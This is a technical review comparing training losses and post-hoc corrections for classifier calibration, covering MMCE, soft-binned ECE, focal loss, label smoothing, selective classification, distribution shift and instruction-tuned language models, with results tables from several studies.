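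Wang and colleagues concluded that researchers should design training and correction together. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) does this by training the correction alongside the network, with the same batches and cross-entropy loss but a lower learning rate. The simplest version adds no parameters and only lowers the learning rate of the network's last layer. On three image datasets, the joint versions mostly matched or beat the corresponding post-hoc corrections in accuracy, log loss and Brier score without a calibration set, though most differences were within the variation between runs.

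### Calibration penalties on top of other losses

In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) concluded that training for calibration beats cross-entropy followed by scaling, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues concluded. They combined three main losses (cross-entropy, focal loss and squared error) with several penalties, including MMCE and two new ones.

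One new penalty, SB-ECE, is a version of ECE without sharp bin edges. Each prediction belongs partly to every bin, in proportion to exp(−(r − ξ)²/T), where r is the confidence, ξ is the centre of the bin and T sets how sharp the bins are. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a confidence of 0.95 belongs 48% to the top bin, 38% to the next and 13% to the one below that. These shares change smoothly with confidence, so the penalty has a usable gradient.

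The other, S-AvUC, is log(1 + B/G), where B counts predictions that are right but uncertain or wrong but certain, and G counts the rest. Each prediction counts partly as certain and partly as uncertain, depending on how spread out its probabilities are. Unlike MMCE, this penalty isn't zero for a calibrated model, because a tenth of the predictions it makes with 0.9 confidence are wrong and would count mostly as wrong but certain.

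Karandikar and colleagues trained a WideResNet on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ten times for each loss. They tuned the weight of each penalty and the weight decay. They computed ECE with bins of equal size, as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives higher values than the usual average of absolute gaps.

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling |
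|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 9.10% | 5.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77% | 4.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal | 78.3% | 4.66% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal + SB-ECE | 78.6% | 2.30% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal + S-AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57% | 4.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.5% | 5.59% | 1.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 95.0% | 1.55% | 1.09% |
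| CIFAR-10 | Focal | 95.0% | 5.45% | 2.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal + SB-ECE | 95.1% | 1.19% | 2.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal + S-AvUC | 94.4% | 1.58% | 1.34% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 75.8% | 3.81% | 2.17% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 75.2% | 3.12% | 2.18% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + SB-ECE | 74.7% | 3.11% | 1.92% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + S-AvUC | 75.6% | 2.26% | 2.02% |

Their headline result is that focal loss with S-AvUC cut ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82% relative to cross-entropy, and by 70% relative to cross-entropy after scaling. The second figure compares scaled cross-entropy (5.36%) with unscaled focal loss and S-AvUC (1.57%). If both are scaled, the reduction is 23%. Leaving out scaling is reasonable where it does harm, as it did for three of the five losses on CIFAR-100, so the gain on that dataset is real. The gain is much smaller on other datasets. On ImageNet, when the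 best version of each is compared, ECE fell from 2.17% to 1.92% and accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

After temperature scaling, the MMCE networks had the lowest ECE in the table on both CIFAR datasets, 24% and 44% below cross-entropy, though accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, scaling removed MMCE's advantage.

Karandikar and colleagues also report the penalties' effect sizes, the average reduction in ECE divided by the standard deviation between runs. By that measure, the effects of S-AvUC, MMCE and SB-ECE are all enormous, with or without temperature scaling. But networks trained the same way vary little, so a modest but repeatable gain produces a huge effect size. For example, MMCE reduces ECE on CIFAR-100 from 5.36% to 4.06%, which gives an effect size of about 3.5, when 2 already counts as huge.

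Temperature scaling did little to improve calibration when squared error was the main loss. After scaling, ECE was 5.2% on CIFAR-100, about the same as with cross-entropy, and 5.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.0% for cross-entropy. Karandikar and colleagues cite Hui and Belkin for this loss, so it may be the version without softmax rather than the Brier loss.

### Interleaved training

A calibration penalty has nothing to correct once a network has memorised its training set. In Karandikar and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy did this on both CIFAR datasets. ECE, computed with the usual formula, was 0.05% on the training images and 2.7% on the test images for CIFAR-10, and 0.45% and 6.9% for CIFAR-100.

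Interleaved training measures the calibration penalty on images the network hasn't memorised. It splits the training set into a large part and a small one. In each epoch, the network first minimises cross-entropy on the large part, then the penalty on the small part. Because the network doesn't fit the small part's labels through cross-entropy, it still makes mistakes there, and the penalty lowers its confidence to match its accuracy.

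On CIFAR-100, interleaving with S-AvUC lowered ECE from 9.1% to 6.1%, and with SB-ECE to 6.9%. After temperature scaling, ECE was 3.2% with SB-ECE, 5.4% with cross-entropy and 9.1% with S-AvUC. On CIFAR-10, neither penalty improved on cross-entropy, before or after scaling. When training ECE is suspiciously low, for example under 1%, Karandikar and colleagues recommend either interleaving or replacing cross-entropy with a loss that leads to less memorisation, such as focal loss. Interleaving requires setting labelled data aside for calibration, as post-hoc scaling does, so it lacks one attraction of training-time losses.

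### Why studies of MMCE conflict

After temperature scaling on 20 Newsgroups, Mukhoti and colleagues found an ECE of 6.8% for MMCE and 2.4% for cross-entropy, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found 6.2% and 15.8%. The MMCE results are similar, so the conflict is due to Kumar and colleagues' doubtful scaling of the cross-entropy network. With a better temperature, the advantage they found for MMCE would probably have shrunk or vanished.

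Mukhoti and colleagues' temperatures may not be reliable here either, because they too had only 900 validation documents. On a set that small, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 4% over 15 bins. Validation ECE is therefore a very noisy criterion for choosing a temperature, and the 6.8% for MMCE could partly reflect an unlucky choice.

How the temperature is chosen can reverse the order even with plenty of data. Karandikar and colleagues fitted temperatures both by log loss and by their soft version of ECE:

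| Dataset | Loss | ECE, temperature fitted by log loss | ECE, temperature fitted by soft ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 5.36% | 4.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MMCE | 4.06% | 4.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 1.95% | 1.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | With MMCE | 1.09% | 1.45% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 2.17% | 3.32% |
| ImageNet | With MMCE | 2.18% | 2.68% |

On CIFAR-10, MMCE does better with one method and worse with the other. On ImageNet, the two networks perform equally well with the first method. MMCE does clearly better with the second, but only because that method makes both networks worse and harms the MMCE network less.

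The weight of the penalty also matters, mainly for the results before scaling. Kumar and colleagues chose it for each task by cross-validation. Mukhoti and colleagues used a weight of 2 throughout and set their training parameters for the best accuracy, which favours a weak penalty. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues' MMCE networks were slightly worse calibrated than the cross-entropy networks in all four cases, whereas Kumar and colleagues had cut ECE by about two thirds or more.

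The same difference appears in the very confident predictions. Kumar and colleagues' MMCE ResNet-110 gave 72% of CIFAR-10 test images a confidence above 0.99, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues' gave 97.7% a confidence that high and was right on 96.7% of those, almost exactly like cross-entropy. After scaling, about 11% of the images remained above 0.99 with either loss. Mukhoti and colleagues' results did not reproduce the original paper's best evidence that MMCE preserves justified confidence.

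Training accuracy is another possible explanation, but at most a partial one. MMCE stops restraining confidence once a network has memorised its training set, as Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on CIFAR-10 when trained with cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy also led to memorisation in Karandikar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, yet MMCE cut ECE there from 5.6% to 1.6%. They had tuned both the penalty and the weight decay, and a penalty that is strong enough early in training may keep the network from memorising the training set.

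Horowitz and Gal's comparison from October 2026 controls for most of these factors. They tried MMCE weights from 1 to 20, chose among them by validation log loss, fitted the temperature by log loss and averaged several runs, usually four. For 20 Newsgroups they followed the original MMCE code. Log loss after scaling was:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | MMCE | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.181 |
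| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.807 | 0.831 | 0.768 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.442 | 1.461 | 1.495 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.293 |
| Jannis (tabular) | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.758 |

MMCE was worse than cross-entropy on every image pair but better on 20 Newsgroups, where it also beat cross-entropy in the original paper, by a far larger margin. The margin here, 0.034, is about as large as the typical difference between two single runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, comparing one run of each loss would put cross-entropy ahead about one time in six, so chance alone may explain Mukhoti and colleagues' result.

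The image results don't strictly contradict the gains that Karandikar and colleagues reported for MMCE on CIFAR. They selected settings by ECE, within a limit on lost accuracy, and reported ECE. Horowitz and Gal used log loss for both, which also reflects any accuracy lost to the penalty. A penalty on calibration error can improve ECE while worsening log loss.

In the same table, focal loss had a lower log loss than cross-entropy on all four CIFAR pairs, though the difference was clear only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Its log loss was higher on Tiny-ImageNet and on both tabular datasets shown. Wang and colleagues had found scaled focal loss worse calibrated than scaled cross-entropy on all four of their datasets, while Mukhoti and colleagues found it better calibrated on all eleven pairs. The tuning differed here too. Wang and colleagues chose γ by ECE before scaling and so used γ =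 5 on CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

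## Do the losses help a model recognise its errors and unfamiliar data?

People often use a classifier's confidence to decide which of its predictions to trust. In selective classification, they keep a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Since the threshold can be set on validation data, only the order of the confidences matters, not their values.

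### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two models classify the same 100 images and get the same 80 right. Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Model B gives 0.99 to its 80 right predictions and 0.97 to its 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0% | 18.6% |
| Errors among the 80 most confident predictions | about 16 | 0 |
| AUROC | 50% | 100% |

AUROC here is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the same measure as the AUC in the basketball study. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but a user who wants to reject 20 of its predictions can only pick them at random. A confidence threshold of 0.98 removes all of Model B's errors, even though the model is badly overconfident.

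Temperature scaling would lower Model B's confidences without improving its ranking. Dividing the logits by T can never change the order of two predictions by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are more, because confidence then depends on the gap between the top logit and every other one. For example, a ten-class model might classify one image with a top logit 2 above one other logit and 20 above the remaining eight, giving a confidence of 0.881. On a second image, the top logit might be 4.5 above all nine others, giving 0.909. With T = 2, these confidences become 0.731 and 0.513, so the order reverses.

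*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats such reversals as rare in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise concludes that a correction improves selective classification only if it changes the order of the predictions. It cites a 2023 study in which temperature scaling did help, and a 2024 study in which AUROC consistently fell with more flexible corrections, including histogram binning, which erases any ranking within a bin.

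### Detecting misclassified inputs

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether methods that improve calibration also help a user spot errors. They trained four networks on each CIFAR dataset, three times per method. The methods included label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, but not the Brier loss or MMCE. These are the AUROC values in per cent for separating right predictions from wrong ones:

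| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, label smoothing | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 82.9 |
| WideResNet | 93.2 | 85.3 | 87.8 | 86.8 |
| DenseNet | 92.9 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 84.7 |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC in all eight cases, by 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 2 points on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage rose from 1.0% to 2.5%. AUROC fell less on ImageNet, by 0.9 points for a ResNet-18. An extended version of the study, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), repeated the CIFAR experiments with three of the networks and found drops of 9 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. Like the original study, it did not test the Brier loss or MMCE.

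Label smoothing makes errors harder to detect mainly among the most confident predictions. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions also accepts 45.0% of errors with cross-entropy and 44.8% with label smoothing. The gap in AUROC therefore comes from stricter thresholds, which are the ones that matter when mistakes are serious.

Focal loss and mixup also lowered AUROC in all eight cases, though focal loss never lowered it by more than 1.4 points. But mixup raised accuracy enough to reduce the average selective risk for three of the four CIFAR-100 networks.

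Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised AUROC by at most 0.24 points, even when they chose the best temperature on the test set. Temperatures fitted on validation data lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the effect of temperature scaling on how predictions rank by confidence is not always negligible.

Zhu and colleagues explain the harm by splitting a proper loss into calibration error, grouping loss and noise that no model can remove. Calibration methods can reduce calibration error by lowering confidence in every prediction, including correct ones, while the grouping loss grows. In support, they show that the confidence distributions for correct and wrong predictions overlap more after smoothing. The 2022 paper also shows that smoothing raises ECE when it is measured only on correctly classified images. This is weaker evidence because accuracy on those images is 100%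 by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident on them.

Calibration and AUROC can improve together. Zhu and colleagues achieved this without a calibration loss by combining two techniques designed to find flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. One averages the weights from several points in training, and the other minimises the loss under the worst small perturbation of the weights. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the combination raised AUROC from 90.8% to 93.8% and cut ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 85.0% to 87.2%, and ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4%.

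In the late epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell while accuracy was still rising, so stopping early would have given a better ranking but more errors. With the flat-minima method, AUROC kept improving to the end.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the broader conclusion that calibration hurts error detection, and argues that calibration can help in certain tasks with proper techniques. The flat-minima results are compatible with that view, but they don't weaken the case against label smoothing.

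There is little evidence on whether MMCE ranks predictions better than cross-entropy does. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) tested several calibration losses, including MMCE, and found that all of them had a higher selective risk than its own method, which reshapes the network's internal representation. That result doesn't establish how MMCE compares with cross-entropy. The best evidence that MMCE might rank predictions better is still the 2018 count of predictions above 0.99, which later experiments did not reproduce.

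### Label smoothing on larger tasks

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing on larger tasks and tried to explain the harm. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. All models were trained from scratch, and only the smoothing strength α varied. They left out mixup and similar methods because these also alter the labels.

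Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models had to answer every case. As the share of cases they answered fell, the smoothed models soon had higher error rates than the cross-entropy ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When the researchers allowed an error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model could answer almost none of the cases. In one street scene, the cross-entropy and smoothed networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the cross-entropy network was much less certain.

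The harm grew on data unlike the training set. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, then accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions:

| Training | Photographs accepted (errors) | Sketches accepted (errors) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7,940 (94) | 1,148 (74) | 1.8% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7,422 (174) | 1,666 (296) | 5.2% |
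| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 6,808 (225) | 2,280 (549) | 8.5% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 6,726 (258) | 2,362 (647) | 10.0% |

Even the usual strength of 0.1 nearly tripled the number of errors. Most of the additional errors were on sketches, and the model trained at this strength was wrong on nearly one in five of the sketches it accepted.

These results may affect people who never chose label smoothing. In two earlier benchmarks, many accurate ImageNet models were surprisingly poor at selective classification. Xia and colleagues point out that many of those models were trained with label smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it.

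### The gradient on the top logit

A network that learned the smoothed targets exactly would still rank its predictions correctly, because smoothing lowers the highest true probabilities without changing their order. The explanation therefore has to involve imperfect learning. Xia and colleagues look for it in the gradient. Let q_k be the true probability of class k. Averaged over labels, the gradient on logit k is still prediction minus target, and smoothing changes the target from q_k to (1 − α) q_k + α/K. That adds

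α (q_k − 1/K)

to the gradient, so smoothing pushes a logit down in proportion to the true probability of its class. For the predicted class, that is the probability that the prediction is right. (The 1/K term is the same for every logit, so the softmax cancels it.)

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives two images the same confidence, but its prediction is right with probability 0.95 for one and 0.50 for the other. With α = 0.1, label smoothing adds 0.095 to the gradient on the top logit of the first image and 0.050 to that of the second. It therefore pushes the top logit down almost twice as strongly for the prediction that is more likely to be right, and the less reliable prediction can end up with the higher confidence.

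The ResNet-50's outputs on held-out photographs fit this explanation. After training with label smoothing, its wrong predictions tended to have a higher top logit than correct predictions of equal confidence, but after training with cross-entropy the difference was small.

But the argument concerns gradients on training images, and it works best while the network still misclassifies some of them. Each training image normally has one label, so once the network classifies every image correctly, smoothing applies the same push of α(1 − 1/K) to every top logit. Networks often classify all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, yet the drop in AUROC was largest on that dataset. The imbalance earlier in training may have lasting effects, or the tight clusters that smoothing produces may cause part of the harm.

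### Repairing the ranking

If the top logit helps to tell right predictions from wrong ones, a score that uses it should recover some of the lost ranking. Xia and colleagues tested logit normalisation, a correction that Cattelan and Silva had proposed. It subtracts the average logit from each logit to give u_1 to u_K, then replaces confidence with

max_k u_k / (Σ_j |u_j|^s)^(1/s)

The exponent s is the value that gives the lowest average selective risk on validation data.

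Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, but it changes this ratio unless the average logit is subtracted first. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of 6, 3 and 2 both give a confidence of 0.936. With s = 2, the ratio is 0.970 for the first set and 0.857 for the second, so the prediction with the higher top logit ranks lower. Subtracting the average would remove the difference in this example, but it had little effect in the actual networks, where the average was already close to zero and the few largest logits dominated the score.

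Logit normalisation recovered most of the performance the smoothed models had lost and kept their slightly better accuracy. It barely changed the cross-entropy models, as expected if their top logits contain no extra information about errors. However, it needs labelled validation data, as temperature scaling does, and its score is not a probability, so a user who needs both a good ranking and calibrated probabilities has to compute them separately.

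### Images from outside the training classes

A deployed classifier also meets inputs that belong to none of its classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 are less certain about house numbers from SVHN, and about CIFAR-10 test images with heavy random noise. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher entropy than a familiar one. The values are in per cent, before temperature scaling:

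| Unfamiliar data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier | MMCE | Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 68.7 | 94.8 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 96.8 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 72.0 | 85.1 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 81.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 |

Compared with cross-entropy, the Brier loss appears to improve the detection of house numbers (SVHN) by 33 points with the ResNet-110, but is 2 points worse with the WideResNet. The Brier result hardly changed between the networks, while the cross-entropy result moved by 35 points, so the apparent gain comes from the very poor result of the ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether the architecture or an unlucky run caused that result. The SVHN rows therefore can't be used to rank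 the losses or to estimate how much the Brier loss or MMCE helps.

Label smoothing had the lowest or second-lowest value in all four rows of the table, and focal loss beat cross-entropy in each. The Brier loss beat cross-entropy on noisy images with both networks, by 4 to 7 points. Temperature scaling never changed a value by more than 2.4 points. The noise test is a doubtful measure of familiarity, though, because a noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat, and low confidence isn't warranted if the network can still recognise it.

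Kalampalikis and colleagues provide a more recent test that reports the spread between runs. They trained ResNet-101 networks on three datasets and measured how well confidence separated the test images from images in other datasets:

| Training data | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 95.3 ± 0.3 | 80.6 ± 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.0 ± 2.7 | 85.1 ± 2.4 | 72.2 ± 6.9 |
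| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 ± 1.3 | 73.2 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 3.0 |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 12 to 14 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it scored slightly higher than cross-entropy, but the difference was smaller than the spread in label smoothing's own results. Its spread on CIFAR-10 was 6.9 points, so the result from a single network trained with label smoothing can be misleading.

Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a more basic reason not to expect a calibration loss to solve this problem. The best rule for rejecting likely errors can disagree completely with the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. The first depends on the probability of the most likely class, and the second depends on how common such inputs are in the familiar data relative to the unfamiliar data.

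A model that has learned the true probabilities perfectly, under any strictly proper loss, can still be almost certain about an input very unlike its training data. Suppose two equally common classes have one input x, normally distributed around −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The true probability of the class centred on 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). At x = 5, four standard deviations from the nearer centre, that probability is 0.99995, although the training data contain almost nothing there.

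Methods designed to detect unfamiliar data can make a model's errors harder to detect. One such method, LogitNorm, trains on logits scaled to a fixed length. It lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 84.9% to 79.6% for Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Sometimes the classes stay the same but the images change, for instance because of blur, bad weather or a new camera. A temperature fitted on clean images may then be too low, because accuracy falls more than confidence does.

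Karandikar and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR test images corrupted at five levels. Networks trained for calibration had lower ECE than networks trained with cross-entropy and then temperature-scaled. Focal loss and MMCE gave the lowest ECE, although SB-ECE and S-AvUC had done better on clean images. S-AvUC did best on shifted versions of ImageNet. They therefore recommend training for calibration but don't recommend a particular loss.

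Lower confidence overall could explain much of the CIFAR result. The paper's CIFAR-100 network trained with focal loss was underconfident on clean images, which becomes an advantage once corruption lowers accuracy. A higher temperature might have given the cross-entropy network the same advantage. The paper's results give this some support, since fitting the temperature by soft ECE instead of log loss reduced the error under corruption in most cases.

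On ImageNet, the choice of loss affected calibration far less than the distribution shift did. With every loss, ECE rose from under 4% on clean images to 22–24% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the classes. The comparison also left out temperature scaling.

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared label smoothing with scaled cross-entropy on rotated SVHN images and corrupted CIFAR images:

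| Test data | Log loss: cross-entropy / scaled / smoothing | Brier score: cross-entropy / scaled / smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, rotated | 5.29 / 3.05 / 2.19 | 0.94 / 0.85 / 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 2.03 / 1.19 / 1.03 | 0.45 / 0.41 / 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 5.70 / 3.32 / 2.54 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.71 |

Smoothing had the lowest log loss on all three datasets, but its Brier score was clearly better only on CIFAR-100. Log loss penalises confident mistakes without limit, and smoothing's main strength is limiting confidence. The CIFAR-100 result is less informative about well-trained networks because the cross-entropy networks reached only 65.0% accuracy on its clean images.

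So label smoothing can give better probabilities on shifted data and still rank errors badly, as it did on the ImageNet sketches. Lowering the confidence of every prediction reduces the penalty for mistakes but doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

### Natural shifts

Artificial corruption only roughly approximates the changes in data that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with more realistic shifts, including mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models in all, with cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, or label smoothing and the entropy penalty together. They used the same penalty strengths for every task, because a user cannot tune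 them on shifted data that has not arrived yet.

Among models trained from scratch and left uncorrected, label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, and the lowest Brier score in six. In two tasks, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither label smoothing nor the entropy penalty was as consistent alone.

No loss consistently beat cross-entropy after post-hoc correction, so Roschewitz and colleagues concluded that a special training loss is unnecessary for anyone who will correct the probabilities afterwards. This conflicts with the general recommendation from the corruption experiments, but it doesn't refute the results for particular penalties. Cross-entropy and focal loss were the only losses tested in both studies, and Roschewitz and colleagues did not test MMCE or the Brier loss.

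Changing the data used to fit the correction helped more than changing the loss. The researchers added photographs of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Temperature scaling fitted on this mixture was the most consistent method under shift, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures. The added images presumably raise the fitted temperature, because the network has no right answer for them. That would also explain why calibration on ordinary test images was worse in several tasks.

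The same pattern held for classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models. These were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whatever the loss or correction. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further. With averaging, fitting a temperature for each model first worked best, and the texture images often made the result worse.

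## What the losses do in language-model training

A language model is a classifier that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The vocabulary may contain 256,000 tokens, and the usual training loss is cross-entropy. Users usually want to know whether the answer is right rather than how probable the next token was, and any of several probabilities could be used to estimate that.

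### Three probabilities to calibrate

The softmax gives next-token probabilities directly. To get probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question, an evaluator computes the probability of each option's text under the model, then normalises the results so that they add up to 1. A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "0.8" after its answer, but that number is generated text and need not match the network's internal probabilities.

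| What is calibrated | Losses and rewards that act on it |
|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Cross-entropy and label smoothing, directly |
| Probability of an answer option | Cross-entropy and label smoothing, indirectly; Brier-type rewards, directly |
| Stated confidence | Brier and log rewards |

When a language model writes its confidence as text, such as "0.8", gradients can't pass through the step that samples those digits. Researchers therefore usually score the finished text and train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

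A stated confidence can also mean either the chance that one particular response is right or the chance that the model answers the question correctly when sampled afresh. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, a confidence of 0.6 is exactly right for the question, but its expected squared error against a single response is 0.24, the variance of an outcome that occurs 60% of the time. They prove that the Brier scores for the two meanings always differ by this variance. Most training methods target the single response.

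### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, with cross-entropy on each token of the response. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that this tuning makes models overconfident. They tested open models before and after tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and saw the same shift whichever instruction data the developers had used.

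They then tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at α = 0.1. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. ECE on MMLU was:

| Tuning data | Mistral-7B, without / with smoothing | LLaMA3-8B, without / with | Gemma2-2B, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 / 0.094 | 0.113 / 0.073 | 0.343 / 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 0.096 / 0.028 | 0.050 / 0.012 | 0.341 / 0.020 |
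| OpenHermes | 0.071 / 0.014 | 0.038 / 0.016 | 0.353 / 0.016 |

With two further tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, there were 27 comparisons. Smoothing lowered ECE in all of them, and accuracy never moved by more than 1.1 points. (One result may be a copying error, since Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B have identical HellaSwag figures after tuning on Alpaca.)

Smoothing was less reliable on images, and vocabulary size may explain the difference. Smoothing biases models towards underconfidence by mixing α/K into every target, but with α = 0.1 and 256,000 tokens, α/K is only about 0.0000004. If the options are the single tokens A to D, smoothing multiplies their true probabilities by 0.9 and adds almost nothing. Normalising over the four options cancels the 0.9, so a model that learned the smoothed targets exactly would still have calibrated option probabilities.

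By the same arithmetic, the targets put no real cap on confidence in an option. Smoothing must therefore reduce overconfidence indirectly, probably by restraining the logits as a whole. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove something close to this. They show that the uniform part of the smoothed loss exceeds the average gap between the top logit and the others by at most log K, so lowering one tends to lower the other.

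Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, extended the experiment to other languages. They tuned on data from widely used languages and tested on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages:

| Model | ECE before tuning | OpenHermes, without / with smoothing | Tulu3Mixture, without / with smoothing |
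|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.185 / 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 / 0.043 | 0.066 / 0.046 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 / 0.032 | 0.073 / 0.038 |

Label smoothing brought ECE back to roughly its level before tuning. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, ordinary tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing prevented much of that rise in confidence.

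The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options in 29 languages. Smoothing lowered ECE for all six combinations of model and data, but only from 0.159 to 0.153 for LLaMA3.1-8B tuned on OpenHermes. Tuning without smoothing lowered Mistral-7B's ECE on this test from 0.150 to about 0.13, so instruction tuning does not always harm calibration.

The main results of both studies compare label smoothing only with plain cross-entropy. It remains unclear whether smoothing is better than temperature scaling, which also adjusts option probabilities and requires no retraining.

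### Large vocabularies and small hidden sizes

Smoothing helped smaller models less. When Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned LLaMA3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same data, the improvement shrank with the model. They attribute this to the last layer, which turns a hidden vector of D numbers into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. If the weights and activations have a limited size, the logit vector can be no longer than some R proportional to √D. The highest probability any token can then reach is about

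1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−R))

With R = 12, the limit on the model's confidence is 84% for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 39% for one of 256,000. Quadrupling the hidden size doubles R to 24, which raises the limit above 99.99% for both. On this account, a small model with a large vocabulary can't become overconfident, so there is no overconfidence for label smoothing to correct.

The mathematics is sound but may not explain the experiments. It treats the size of the weights and activations as given, whereas cross-entropy training tends to increase the weights. It also applies to the whole vocabulary, while the tests measure confidence among a few options. Logits that limit the top token to 39% over the whole vocabulary would give it 99.998% in a choice of four.

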